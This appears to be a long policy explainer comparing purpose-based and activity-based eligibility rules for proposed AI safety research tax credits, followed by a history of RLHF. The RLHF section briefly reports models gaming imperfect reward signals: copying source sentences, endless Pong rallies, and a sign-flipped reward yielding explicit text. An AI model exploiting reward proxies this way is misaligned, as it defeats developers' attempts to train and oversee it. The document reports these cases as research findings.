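# Purpose-based versus activity-based eligibility for AI safety tax credits

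## Two ways to define the work that earns the credit

A tax credit for AI safety research would let a company subtract from its tax bill a share of what it spends on making AI less dangerous. This research includes work on systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, on systems that could help someone build a weapon, and on keeping people able to correct or switch off a system that goes wrong. As of December 2026, no government appears to have enacted such a credit, though academics and advocacy groups in the United States have proposed one. Any version would need a rule for deciding which spending counts.

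An eligibility rule can define qualifying work by its purpose or by listing specific activities. The choice matters most for dual-use work, meaning work that makes a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that human raters prefer, began partly as safety research and became a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

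### How a research credit works

Most of the rules an AI safety credit would need already exist in the general research credit, which the US Congress created in 1981 and made permanent in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022) explains the calculation. A company adds up its qualifying spending for the year, which is mostly the wages of researchers and their direct supervisors, plus supplies and leased computer time. Buildings, equipment and overheads do not count. The company then subtracts a base amount, meant to approximate what it would have spent without the credit, and multiplies the remainder by the credit rate. The regular rate is 20%. A simplified version, which accounts for most of the money claimed, has a rate of 14% and a base equal to half the company's average qualifying spending over the previous three years.

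The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hypothetical company that spent $55 million on qualifying research in 2022, after averaging $58 million over the previous three years. The base amount is half that average, or $29 million. The company earned a 14% credit on the $26 million it spent above the base, worth $3.6 million, even though it had cut its research spending from $60 million the year before. The base amount is only a rough guess at what a firm would have spent anyway, and the Congressional Research Service reports no evidence that it is reliable.

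The company prepares its own claim, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, may audit it afterwards. A company that owes no tax cannot use the credit immediately but can carry it forward for up to 20 years.

A credit reduces a company's tax bill directly, whereas a deduction reduces only its taxable income. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal online proposal, suggested that a company might deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary, which would save it 10.5 cents per dollar of salary at the US corporate tax rate of 21%. The 25% credit in the *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would save 25 cents.

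### Why a government might pay

The usual economic case for subsidising research is that the firm paying for it collects only part of the return. Competitors take products apart to see how they work, and researchers take what they know to their next employer. The Congressional Research Service reports that numerous studies estimate the average return to society at two to four times the return to the firm. Firms therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

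Safety research has this problem too. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough safety technique bears the cost of finding it, while its competitors adopt it free. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also argue, in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, that AI laboratories keep the rewards of powerful systems but leave society with the gravest risks, such as malicious use and loss of human control. They estimate that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. If a laboratory lowers the chance of a disaster, most of the people it protects are not its customers and will never pay for the protection. This is true even of a technique the laboratory keeps secret and uses only on its own models.

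Arbel answers the objection that the leading laboratories already have plenty of money by arguing that the credit would address how they allocate it. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account later left the team with 1% to 2%. On this view, the credit works by influencing a research director's decision about where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of processors, so the director needs to know when making that decision whether the project will qualify.

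### The two definitions

Under a purpose-based definition, spending qualifies because of what the work is meant to achieve, here a reduction in risk from AI. Under an activity-based definition, spending qualifies because the work is of a kind named on a list. In a statute they might look like this:

This purpose-based definition is invented for illustration: "Qualified safety research is research that the taxpayer undertakes for the purpose of reducing the risk of serious harm from an artificial intelligence system."

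> An invented example of an activity-based definition reads, "Qualified safety research is research on interpretability, adversarial testing, or any other method that the Secretary lists by regulation."

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an output. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers can find faults before others do.

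A legislature can also combine a purpose test with an activity test. Under the current regulation for the general US research credit (eCFR), a company must undertake research "for the purpose of discovering information that is technological in nature", and substantially all of the research activities must be part of a process of experimentation. The statute also excludes some work, including market surveys, social science research and research abroad.

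### Four readings of purpose

"Purpose" is ambiguous in law, and a purpose-based credit could depend on any of four questions. For example, a laboratory might spend $10 million training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The refusals would reduce a risk to the public and also reassure the banks and hospitals that might buy the model.

The *declared purpose* is the aim the laboratory states in its own documents. If the laboratory states in its project plan that the work is meant to reduce misuse, the work qualifies. An examiner can check this in an afternoon, but the laboratory writes these documents itself and will write them with the credit in mind.

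The *dominant purpose* is the main aim among several. An examiner judges it from budgets, internal messages and launch plans as well as the claimant's own statement. Australia's research incentive has a test of this kind. The test gives a single answer even when motives are mixed, so when two aims are nearly equal, a small piece of evidence can decide the outcome for the whole $10 million.

Work passes the *but-for test* if the laboratory would not have done it without the safety aim. This test is easy to confuse with dominant purpose, but the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the work costs $10 million, and the laboratory values the extra sales at $8 million and the reduction in risk at $3 million. Sales are the dominant purpose, but they would not have covered the cost alone, so the work passes the but-for test. If the sales are instead worth $11 million and the reduction in risk $20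 million, safety is the dominant purpose, but the work fails the but-for test because the laboratory would have done it for the sales alone.

Under either test, a laboratory can earn the credit for work it would have done without it. In the first example, the two benefits total $11 million, which exceeds the $10 million cost, so the project would have gone ahead anyway. A 25% credit cuts that cost to $7.5 million, so it changes the decision only if the project is worth between $7.5 million and $10 million to the laboratory. The general research credit is meant to address this problem through the base amount, which applies to the company as a whole rather than to individual projects.

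The last reading is *actual effect*, which asks whether the work in fact made anyone safer. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a question about purpose, though people drift into it when they argue over whether a project was "really" safety work. It also can't be answered until the results are in. US tax regulations on research spending have long treated the success or failure of the product as irrelevant to eligibility, with good reason. Research that fails can still have been worth trying, and a firm that collects only on success bears more of the risk the subsidy was meant to share.

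### Two errors and what they cost

Under any definition, examiners will sometimes grant the credit for work that is not safety work and sometimes deny it for work that is. The cost of each error is reflected in how much the public pays for each extra dollar of safety research, meaning research that would not have happened without the credit.

Suppose laboratories would spend $75 million a year on safety research without a credit, and a 25% credit on all qualifying spending raises this to $100 million. The government gives up $25 million in tax and gets $25 million of extra research. This one-to-one ratio is close to the average that the Congressional Research Service reports from studies of the general research credit.

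If the definition is too loose, laboratories could also claim for, in this example, $40 million of ordinary product work they would have done anyway. A definition that is too tight could exclude new methods. In the same example, new methods account for $40 million of the $100 million, and $15 million of this is extra, because new methods have the least commercial value and so depend most on the credit. Established methods account for the other $60 million, of which $10 million is extra.

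| Invented example, $ millions | Spending that earns the credit | Tax given up | Extra safety research | Public cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate definition | 100 | 25 | 25 | $1.00 |
| Pays for product work | 140 | 35 | 25 | $1.40 |
| Excludes new methods | 60 | 15 | 10 | $1.50 |
| Both errors at once | 100 | 25 | 10 | $2.50 |

The second error does not always raise the cost per dollar. If new methods responded to the credit no more strongly than established ones, excluding them would leave the figure at $1.00, and the only loss would be the research that never took place. The bottom row is worrying because the tax given up is exactly what it would be under an accurate definition, so a finance ministry watching the total would not notice the error.

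The first error is an old problem. A company can commit it by relabelling, which means reporting existing work under the subsidised heading without changing what it does. In a 1999 review summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen warned that their dollar-for-dollar estimate might be too high because the research credit gave companies an incentive to reclassify other spending as research. Arbel concedes that the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work is the most serious objection to a safety credit. He replies that laboratories already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to redirect a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. He may be right about redirecting money, but his reply does not address relabelling, where a laboratory redirects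 nothing and collects 25 cents on the dollar for work it already planned.

The $1.00 starting point may also be optimistic for large firms. A 2020 study of 20 OECD countries, also summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that firms with 250 or more employees added 0.4 euros of research for each euro of tax subsidy, while firms with fewer than 50 added more than 1.4. At 0.4, the public pays 2.50 euros for each extra euro of research, even if no firm misclassifies its spending. The researchers thought the difference had less to do with headcount than with how much research a firm was doing when it first received the subsidy, so a frontier laboratory that already does a lot of research would probably be at the low end too.

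### Rules and standards

The choice between a list and a purpose resembles an older choice in law between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because its exact requirements are unclear until a court considers the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for officials judging them later. The legislature bears the cost of writing a law only once, but others bear the cost of applying it every time, so rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar.

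In a simple comparison, let *F* be the additional cost of writing a good list instead of a purpose clause, *s* the saving in advice and audit costs on each project, and *n* the number of projects the list covers before it needs rewriting. The list is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. If *F* is $5 million and *s* is $50,000, the list pays for itself after 100 projects. A credit open to every manufacturer in the country would cover that many almost at once. Six AI laboratories with ten projects each would produce only 60 a year, so the list would narrowly pay for itself if it lasted two years, but not if it needed rewriting every year.

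The small number of claimants and the fast-changing methods are both reasons not to define eligible work by a list of activities. The general research credit is already concentrated among large companies. In 2013 the largest corporations filed 14% of claims and accounted for 85% of the money. A credit for frontier AI safety would probably be even more concentrated. With so few, large claims, the IRS could examine each laboratory's motives individually.

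Kaplow's second point favors an activity-based definition. People are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Under a purpose-based definition, even excellent tax lawyers cannot tell a large laboratory how an examiner will weigh its internal messages three years later. A research director who thinks a claim has an even chance of surviving an audit will treat a 25% credit as worth 12.5%, and will move fewer engineers to safety work because of it.

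Kaplow also separates *when* a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so neither definition fits neatly as a rule or a standard. A purpose test works much like a rule if an agency approves project plans in advance, and an activity test works like a standard if its terms are vague. If the test said only "interpretability", for example, an examiner would still have to decide most of what qualifies.

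The history of the general research credit shows how slow that work can be. In 1986 Congress, concerned that businesses were claiming the credit for product development, tightened the definition of research and required a process of experimentation. The IRS took twelve years to propose regulations explaining the new tests. Its draft included a "discovery test", which required research to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals in the field. Businesses objected that this was too subjective to work with. The IRS kept the test in final regulations issued in December 2000, but the Treasury retracted them about a month later, and a new draft in December 2001 eliminated the test, as Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001) records. The IRS then adopted final regulations that generally kept the 2001 version and further clarified what counts as a process of experimentation.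 At that pace, laboratories would have stopped using many of the AI safety methods on a list before it took effect.

### What each definition has going for it

A purpose-based definition can cover a method that nobody has named yet, which is a large advantage in a young field, where the most valuable research may be of a kind the drafters never imagined. It also lets an examiner treat the same experiment differently depending on why it was run. A laboratory that tests its model for weaknesses to win a contract would have done so without the credit, and a purpose-based definition gives the government grounds to deny the claim.

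Defenders of a list of eligible activities can answer that the public benefits from a safety technique whatever its inventors intended. Motive plays no part in the economic case for the subsidy. An examiner can confirm from code, logs and timesheets that a team did adversarial testing, whereas evidence of motive comes largely from the claimant, who has the most to gain. A list also spares small firms and university spin-offs the cost of proving their intentions to a tax auditor.

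Both arguments are good, but they conflict on a factual question. Motive matters for public spending only because it helps predict whether the work would have happened without the credit. If a commercial motive predicts that better than the kind of work does, the purpose-based definition wastes less money. If some kinds of safety work have so little commercial value that hardly anyone would do them without the credit, listing those kinds is enough, and nobody needs to examine motives.

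After choosing a definition, a legislature still has to decide who applies it. Tax examiners know little about machine learning. A proposal to reform the general credit would enlist the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic science, to help the IRS judge what counts as basic research. The Congressional Research Service notes that this would bring in expertise but add another layer of review. The legislature also has to decide what evidence to require, and companies already complain that the IRS gives no clear guidance about the records they must keep. Eligibility could be decided before the work begins, when a ruling can still guide a laboratory's choices, or in an audit years later. For dual-use work, the law might allow the full cost, nothing, or a share that an official would have to calculate.

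Any definition also becomes outdated over time. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise a computer-related rule in the general research credit. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) agreed that the regulations may exclude an entire class of technology research if left unchanged.

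## What the existing proposals for an AI safety credit say

Two proposals for an AI safety credit are detailed enough to compare with these definitions, one from the advocacy group ARI and the other from law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel. Both list kinds of work, but several entries are aims rather than activities, and both leave the exact definition for later.

### The eight areas in the ARI proposal

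In March 2025 ARI began urging Republicans in Congress to add its credit to that year's budget reconciliation package, a tax and spending bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Axios reported at the time that lawmakers would probably accept a financial incentive more readily than new AI regulation, which Republicans had almost no interest in passing.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a credit for 25% of a developer's qualifying spending. To claim it, the developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before and publish the findings, with redactions where security required them. It would also have to maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit the risks of its models as they become more capable. The credit would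 expire after ten years.

The memo lists eight areas of qualifying research:

| Area | ARI's wording | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | "Approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values" | An aim, pursued by any method |
| AI security | "Development of protections against adversarial attacks and unauthorized access" | An aim, keeping attackers out |
| Bias and fairness | "Methods for identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes" | An aim, reducing discrimination |
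| Data privacy | "Development of privacy-preserving methodologies" | An aim, though engineers recognise some standard techniques |
| AI safety | "Investigation of robustness and fail-safe mechanisms" | Properties of a system, which also make a product more reliable |
| Transparency | "Advancement of interpretability and explainability measures" | A recognised field of research |
| AI governance | "Development of oversight frameworks and risk management practices" | Policies and procedures |
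| Human-AI collaboration | "Research on effective human-AI interaction paradigms" | A field of research with no stated link to safety |

One way to check whether an entry names an activity or only an aim is to delete the aim and see what remains. Doing this to the alignment entry leaves only "approaches", which could be anything. The transparency entry still includes "interpretability", which a machine learning researcher could recognise from the work itself.

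An examiner reviewing an alignment claim would therefore have to ask what the work was for. Suppose a company spends six months stopping its coding assistant from deleting files that users wanted to keep. The assistant does more of what people intend, and the project plan may well describe the work as alignment, so it would pass a test of declared purpose. It would still fail a but-for test, because customers would have demanded the fix anyway. ARI's wording gives the examiner no basis for choosing between the two tests.

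Other entries are so broad that purpose hardly matters. Redesigning the assistant so that programmers accept more of its suggestions is arguably research on effective interaction, even if they also accept more bad suggestions. Under the governance entry, a company might even claim the cost of writing the Responsible Scaling Policy that it needs to qualify for the credit.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's own explainer, Haykel calls the approach to qualifying research "expansive" and rewords the fairness entry as "Methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits". Under that wording, a company could plausibly claim the credit for making its chatbot work as well in Portuguese as in English. That work is worthwhile, but companies also do it to enter the Brazilian market.

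ARI would leave the definitions to the Treasury and the IRS, which could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The IRS took twelve years to draft its rules on the 1986 changes. If it took as long to draft these definitions, ARI's credit would expire two years before the first draft was ready.

### What the credit would be worth

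Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer, Matrix, which has pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Applying the 25% rate to this spending gives $10 million, which Haykel calls the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income.

Exempting income saves a company much less than a credit of the same size. At the US corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million without any incentive. Exempting $10 million of income saves it 21% of that, or $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit saves the full $10 million. The exemption is worth 5.25 cents per dollar of research, half of what the extra deduction in *Tax incentives for AI safety* would provide.

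Haykel probably means a credit rather than an income exemption. The explainer uses the word "credit" throughout and suggests making the benefit refundable or transferable for developers that are losing money. An exemption wouldn't help those developers because they have no taxable income, but a refundable credit would pay them cash. A bill would still have to specify which one it provides, because the two differ almost fivefold in cost.

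The example also applies the 25% rate to all of Matrix's spending, although the proposal requires spending to rise from year to year. Haykel explains that this requirement is there so that the credit encourages new investment and does not subsidise what companies already do. Suppose Matrix had spent $38 million the year before:

| Matrix, $ millions (the previous year's $38 million is invented) | Tax owed | Tax saved |
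|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 210.0 | 0 |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | 207.9 | 2.1 |
| 25% credit on all $40 million | 200.0 | 10.0 |
| 25% credit on the $2 million increase | 209.5 | 0.5 |

With a credit on all qualifying spending, the government gives up $10 million and research spending rises by $2 million. The government therefore gives up $5 for each extra dollar of research, even if the credit caused the whole increase. A credit on the increase alone would cost 25 cents per extra dollar.

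A credit on all spending that is available only if spending exceeds last year's total also creates a cliff. If Matrix spent $40 million last year and $39.5 million this year, it gets nothing, but classifying another $600,000 of work as safety research would get it about $10 million. In the first year, the company would also have to estimate its own baseline, since no developer has reported spending under these eight headings, and a low estimate would be easier to exceed.

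The threshold would do little to change a fast-growing company's priorities. ARI criticizes developers for spending far more on capabilities than on safety, but a company whose whole budget doubles will probably spend more on safety too. It could pass the threshold every year while safety's share of its budget fell.

ARI's publication condition might do more to separate safety work from product work. Haykel presents it as a way to spread the findings and let outsiders judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. It could also discourage some claims for dual-use work. Publishing a method reveals it to competitors, so a company would forgo the credit if keeping the method secret were worth more than 25 cents per dollar spent. The most commercially valuable work would then tend to go unclaimed, without examiners having to judge a company's motives. This depends on how much a company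 must disclose, which ARI leaves to the agencies. If a vague paper were enough, a company could claim the credit without revealing its method.

The required safety policy cannot separate safety work from product work because it applies to the whole company, so a company with an excellent policy can still claim the credit for product work. Haykel calls the policy a Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's term, and says it must state what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such documents.

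### Broad categories, refined later

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel set out their proposal in a 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, describes rewards for basic and applied safety research, credits for consumers who buy safe AI products, and escalating tax penalties for developers that do not comply. The penalties would pay for public safety research. Their 2026 article, *Racing to Safety*, keeps the research credit and the consumer incentives but would fund public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

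Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed the 2025 draft and wrote that the research incentive would cover alignment research, interpretability, testing whether systems withstand attack, and training staff in secure AI design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge that nobody has precise measures of safety investment. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability development, so the law should start with "broad but verifiable categories" and refine them as the field matures.

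This definition is activity-based and in some respects better than ARI's, because it explicitly names adversarial testing. Alignment research remains the difficult item, because Narotzki describes it as research to ensure that systems behave as intended, which is again an aim rather than an activity. Staff training is easy to verify, but it is not research, so Congress would have to write new rules for it.

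"Verifiable" can also mean either that the work was done or that it was safety work. Timesheets and invoices can show that an engineer spent 600 hours adjusting a model's behaviour, but not whether those hours were alignment research or product development. A broader category leaves more of that judgement to the examiner. Starting with a broad category postpones the work of writing a careful list, but companies would be claiming under the loose version in the meantime and would have good reason to lobby against a tighter one.

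Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their proposed credit on the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Narotzki notes that drug development has clear regulatory endpoints and AI safety does not. An automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), lists some substitutes: the IRS's experience with research claims, mandatory safety documentation and emerging industry benchmarks. The claimant would supply the documentation. The benchmarks are a problem because, as Arbel himself points out, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. Narotzki adds that tax authorities could need extensive retraining or outside help to judge the claims.

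The 2025 draft would still make the credit depend partly on actual effects, because a company could lose benefits it had already received if its AI systems later caused significant safety failures. This would give the company a reason to care about results, but the failure may have nothing to do with the research that earned the credit. A laboratory could do excellent interpretability research, release an unrelated product that fails badly, and have to repay the money. A research director deciding whether to start a project would have to discount the credit for the risk of repayment as well as the risk of an unfavourable audit.

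### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed tax credits related to AI, but apparently none for safety research. The AI Workforce Training Act, listed in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* in mid-2026, would give employers a credit for 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The American Leadership in AI Act includes a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity. Training suits an activity-based definition because an accredited course produces an invoice and a certificate, and an examiner does not need to know why the employer paid for it.

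A related idea is to reward companies whose models pass an independent security audit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or the United Kingdom would enact such an incentive before 2029, and noted that no legislation of this kind had advanced beyond the proposal stage.

In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the leading bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison doesn't mention a tax credit.

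If one of these bills passed, it would still affect a credit. Companies would do legally required testing without a subsidy, so a credit that listed adversarial testing would pay for compliance unless it excluded required work. But a new regulator could give the IRS the technical help it lacks.

None of this would automatically give the IRS a usable figure for safety spending. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures" as a single total that includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A company could calculate that total without deciding which parts were safety work.

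### Would laboratories game the credit?

Arbel's argument that laboratories have little to gain from redirecting a safety subsidy does not cover relabelling. If a laboratory's tax department reports a $40 million product as alignment research, a 25% credit pays the laboratory $10 million for relabelling it. The risk to its reputation is also smaller than Arbel suggests, because tax returns are confidential and outsiders might never learn of the claim.

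To limit gaming, Arbel relies on audits and attestation, in which someone vouches for the claim. He would add public awards and leaderboards for safety achievements, which he considers harder to fake.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of manufacturers, gives some idea of how large the problem could be. It examined the InnoCom programme, which cut a company's profit tax rate to 15% (the standard rate was 25% from 2008) if its research spending reached a set share of sales. The required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones, and companies also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

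A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million would owe 25 million in tax if it reported research spending of 29 million. If it reported 30 million and met the other conditions, it would owe 15 million. Reporting 1 million yuan more in research would save it 10 million in tax, a cliff much like the one in ARI's proposal.

The researchers used tax records from 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size group and not at the thresholds for the others. Large foreign-owned companies, which had paid low tax rates before 2008, began clustering at 3% only after a reform abolished those rates. The researchers estimated that in 2011 the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

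To find out how much of this was real, the researchers looked at companies' administrative expenses. Chinese companies report research under this heading, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels some of its travel budget as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. The researchers found a sudden drop in those other expenses exactly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that companies were manipulating their sales figures or other costs.

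The drop in administrative expenses does not by itself prove relabelling, because some companies may have cut office spending to pay for research or started recording research they had previously missed. The researchers therefore built a model of how large companies choose between doing more research and relabelling other spending. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% at the 10th percentile of companies to 42.3% at the 90th. Their other estimates barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop reflected real cuts. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median participating company.

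If Matrix relabelled spending at the average Chinese rate, $9.7 million of its $40 million would be relabelled, and a true 25% credit would pay $2.4 million for that portion.

Chen and colleagues also used their model to compare InnoCom with a US-style credit of 20% on research spending above a base amount. Let *δ* be the share of reported research that companies have relabelled, and let *g* be the proportional increase in real research. The tax given up for each extra yuan of real research is then:

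0.15 × [1 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (1 + *g*)/*g*]

If no companies relabel spending, the cost is 0.15 yuan, which is the 20% credit after allowing for the 25% profit tax. If companies relabel 24% of their reported spending and real research grows by 10%, the cost rises to about 0.67 yuan. It rises steeply when real research hardly grows, because the government is then paying mostly for relabelled spending. The researchers' simulation gave a cost of 4.13 yuan, which by this formula corresponds to real research growth of only about 1.2%.

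InnoCom's cost ratio was about 2.5, so the ordinary credit was far cheaper without relabelling and considerably more expensive with it. The two were equally expensive when companies relabelled about 14% of reported research. The researchers attribute this to InnoCom requiring companies to apply in advance and undergo a special audit, which concentrated enforcement on fewer firms. They warn that ordinary research credits may be more open to relabelling, even in developed countries.

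The Chinese figures may overstate the relabelling problem for an American safety credit, since the researchers expect it to be worse in developing economies, where enforcement is weaker. If the credit had only a handful of claimants, the IRS could also examine each one closely, as the Chinese authorities did with InnoCom applicants.

A Chinese auditor had to distinguish research from office expenses, but at an AI laboratory the same engineer may do safety and capability work on the same model in the same week, using the same processors. That makes relabelling easier to do and harder to detect. Chen and colleagues found that overstating research by a little cost companies almost nothing, while the cost rose quickly for larger overstatements. A small overstatement by a laboratory might be reporting that an engineer spent 45% of the year on safety when the true figure was closer to 30%. Under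 ARI's threshold, a few such estimates could determine whether the company receives $10 million or nothing.

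## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from alignment research to commercial chatbots

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play old video games. OpenAI spent several years adapting the method to language models, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Some of the same people worked on RLHF throughout and gave both safety and usefulness as reasons for developing it.

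### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet. A model that is good at continuing web pages will not necessarily do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas, none of which included a frog.

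To fix this, the researchers first had contractors write good answers to a sample of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step, known as supervised fine-tuning, helps a lot, but writing good answers is slow. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had also already pointed out that training by imitation doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

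Next, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. People can also judge things they could not produce themselves, such as a backflip.

The researchers then trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

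P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the gap is 3 points, the figure is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

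Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.31 when P is 73%, but it rises to 1.31 when P is 27%, and training then changes the scores more.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable because nobody has to read these answers. In one of OpenAI's earlier experiments, 60,000 human judgements were enough to train a reward model that then scored two million pieces of text.

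The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, however, and a language model can find answers that score well for bad reasons. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

*R*(A) = *r*(A) − *β* log [*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)]

Here *π*(A) is the probability that the language model now gives to the answer, and *π*₀(A) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times more probable, the answer loses about 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

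In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model without the penalty to continue passages of fiction cheerfully, using a program that recognises positive product reviews to score the results. The model's continuations included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which is positive in a sense but doesn't read as fiction.

### Robots and video games

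Earlier researchers had trained agents on human judgements, but only in much simpler settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach could work for large neural networks with a reasonable amount of human effort. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The method used no demonstrations.

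The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a correct scoring formula. They hid the formula from the agents and gave them human comparisons instead. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no formula existed. This took 900 comparisons, which were collected in less than an hour.

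The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents made substantial progress on most, but often fell short of agents trained on the game's own score. In *Qbert* they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained the same way on the real score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the human raters rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front. The results with real human feedback came from a single training run per task, so small differences between the methods do not mean much.

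Collecting feedback was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, on top of about $25 in computing to train an agent on one Atari game.

They also found that they had to keep collecting feedback during training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on the agents' clumsy early behaviour and could not evaluate what came later. One agent playing *Pong*, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

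### Summaries, good and bad

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model with 774 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Labelers saw four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. For simple matters of style, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description.

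The results for summaries were weaker because the model mostly copied from the source text. In its news summaries, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article. After 60,000 judgements, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but a simple program that copied the first three sentences of every text did even better with the raters.

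The researchers instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Confirming that a sentence appears in the article is also much faster than checking a paraphrase, so labelers who relied on this shortcut could do more work. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the researchers intended. Copying did help keep the model's summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of its news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

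One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while optimizing for the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

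Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries a year later with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with them. Labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

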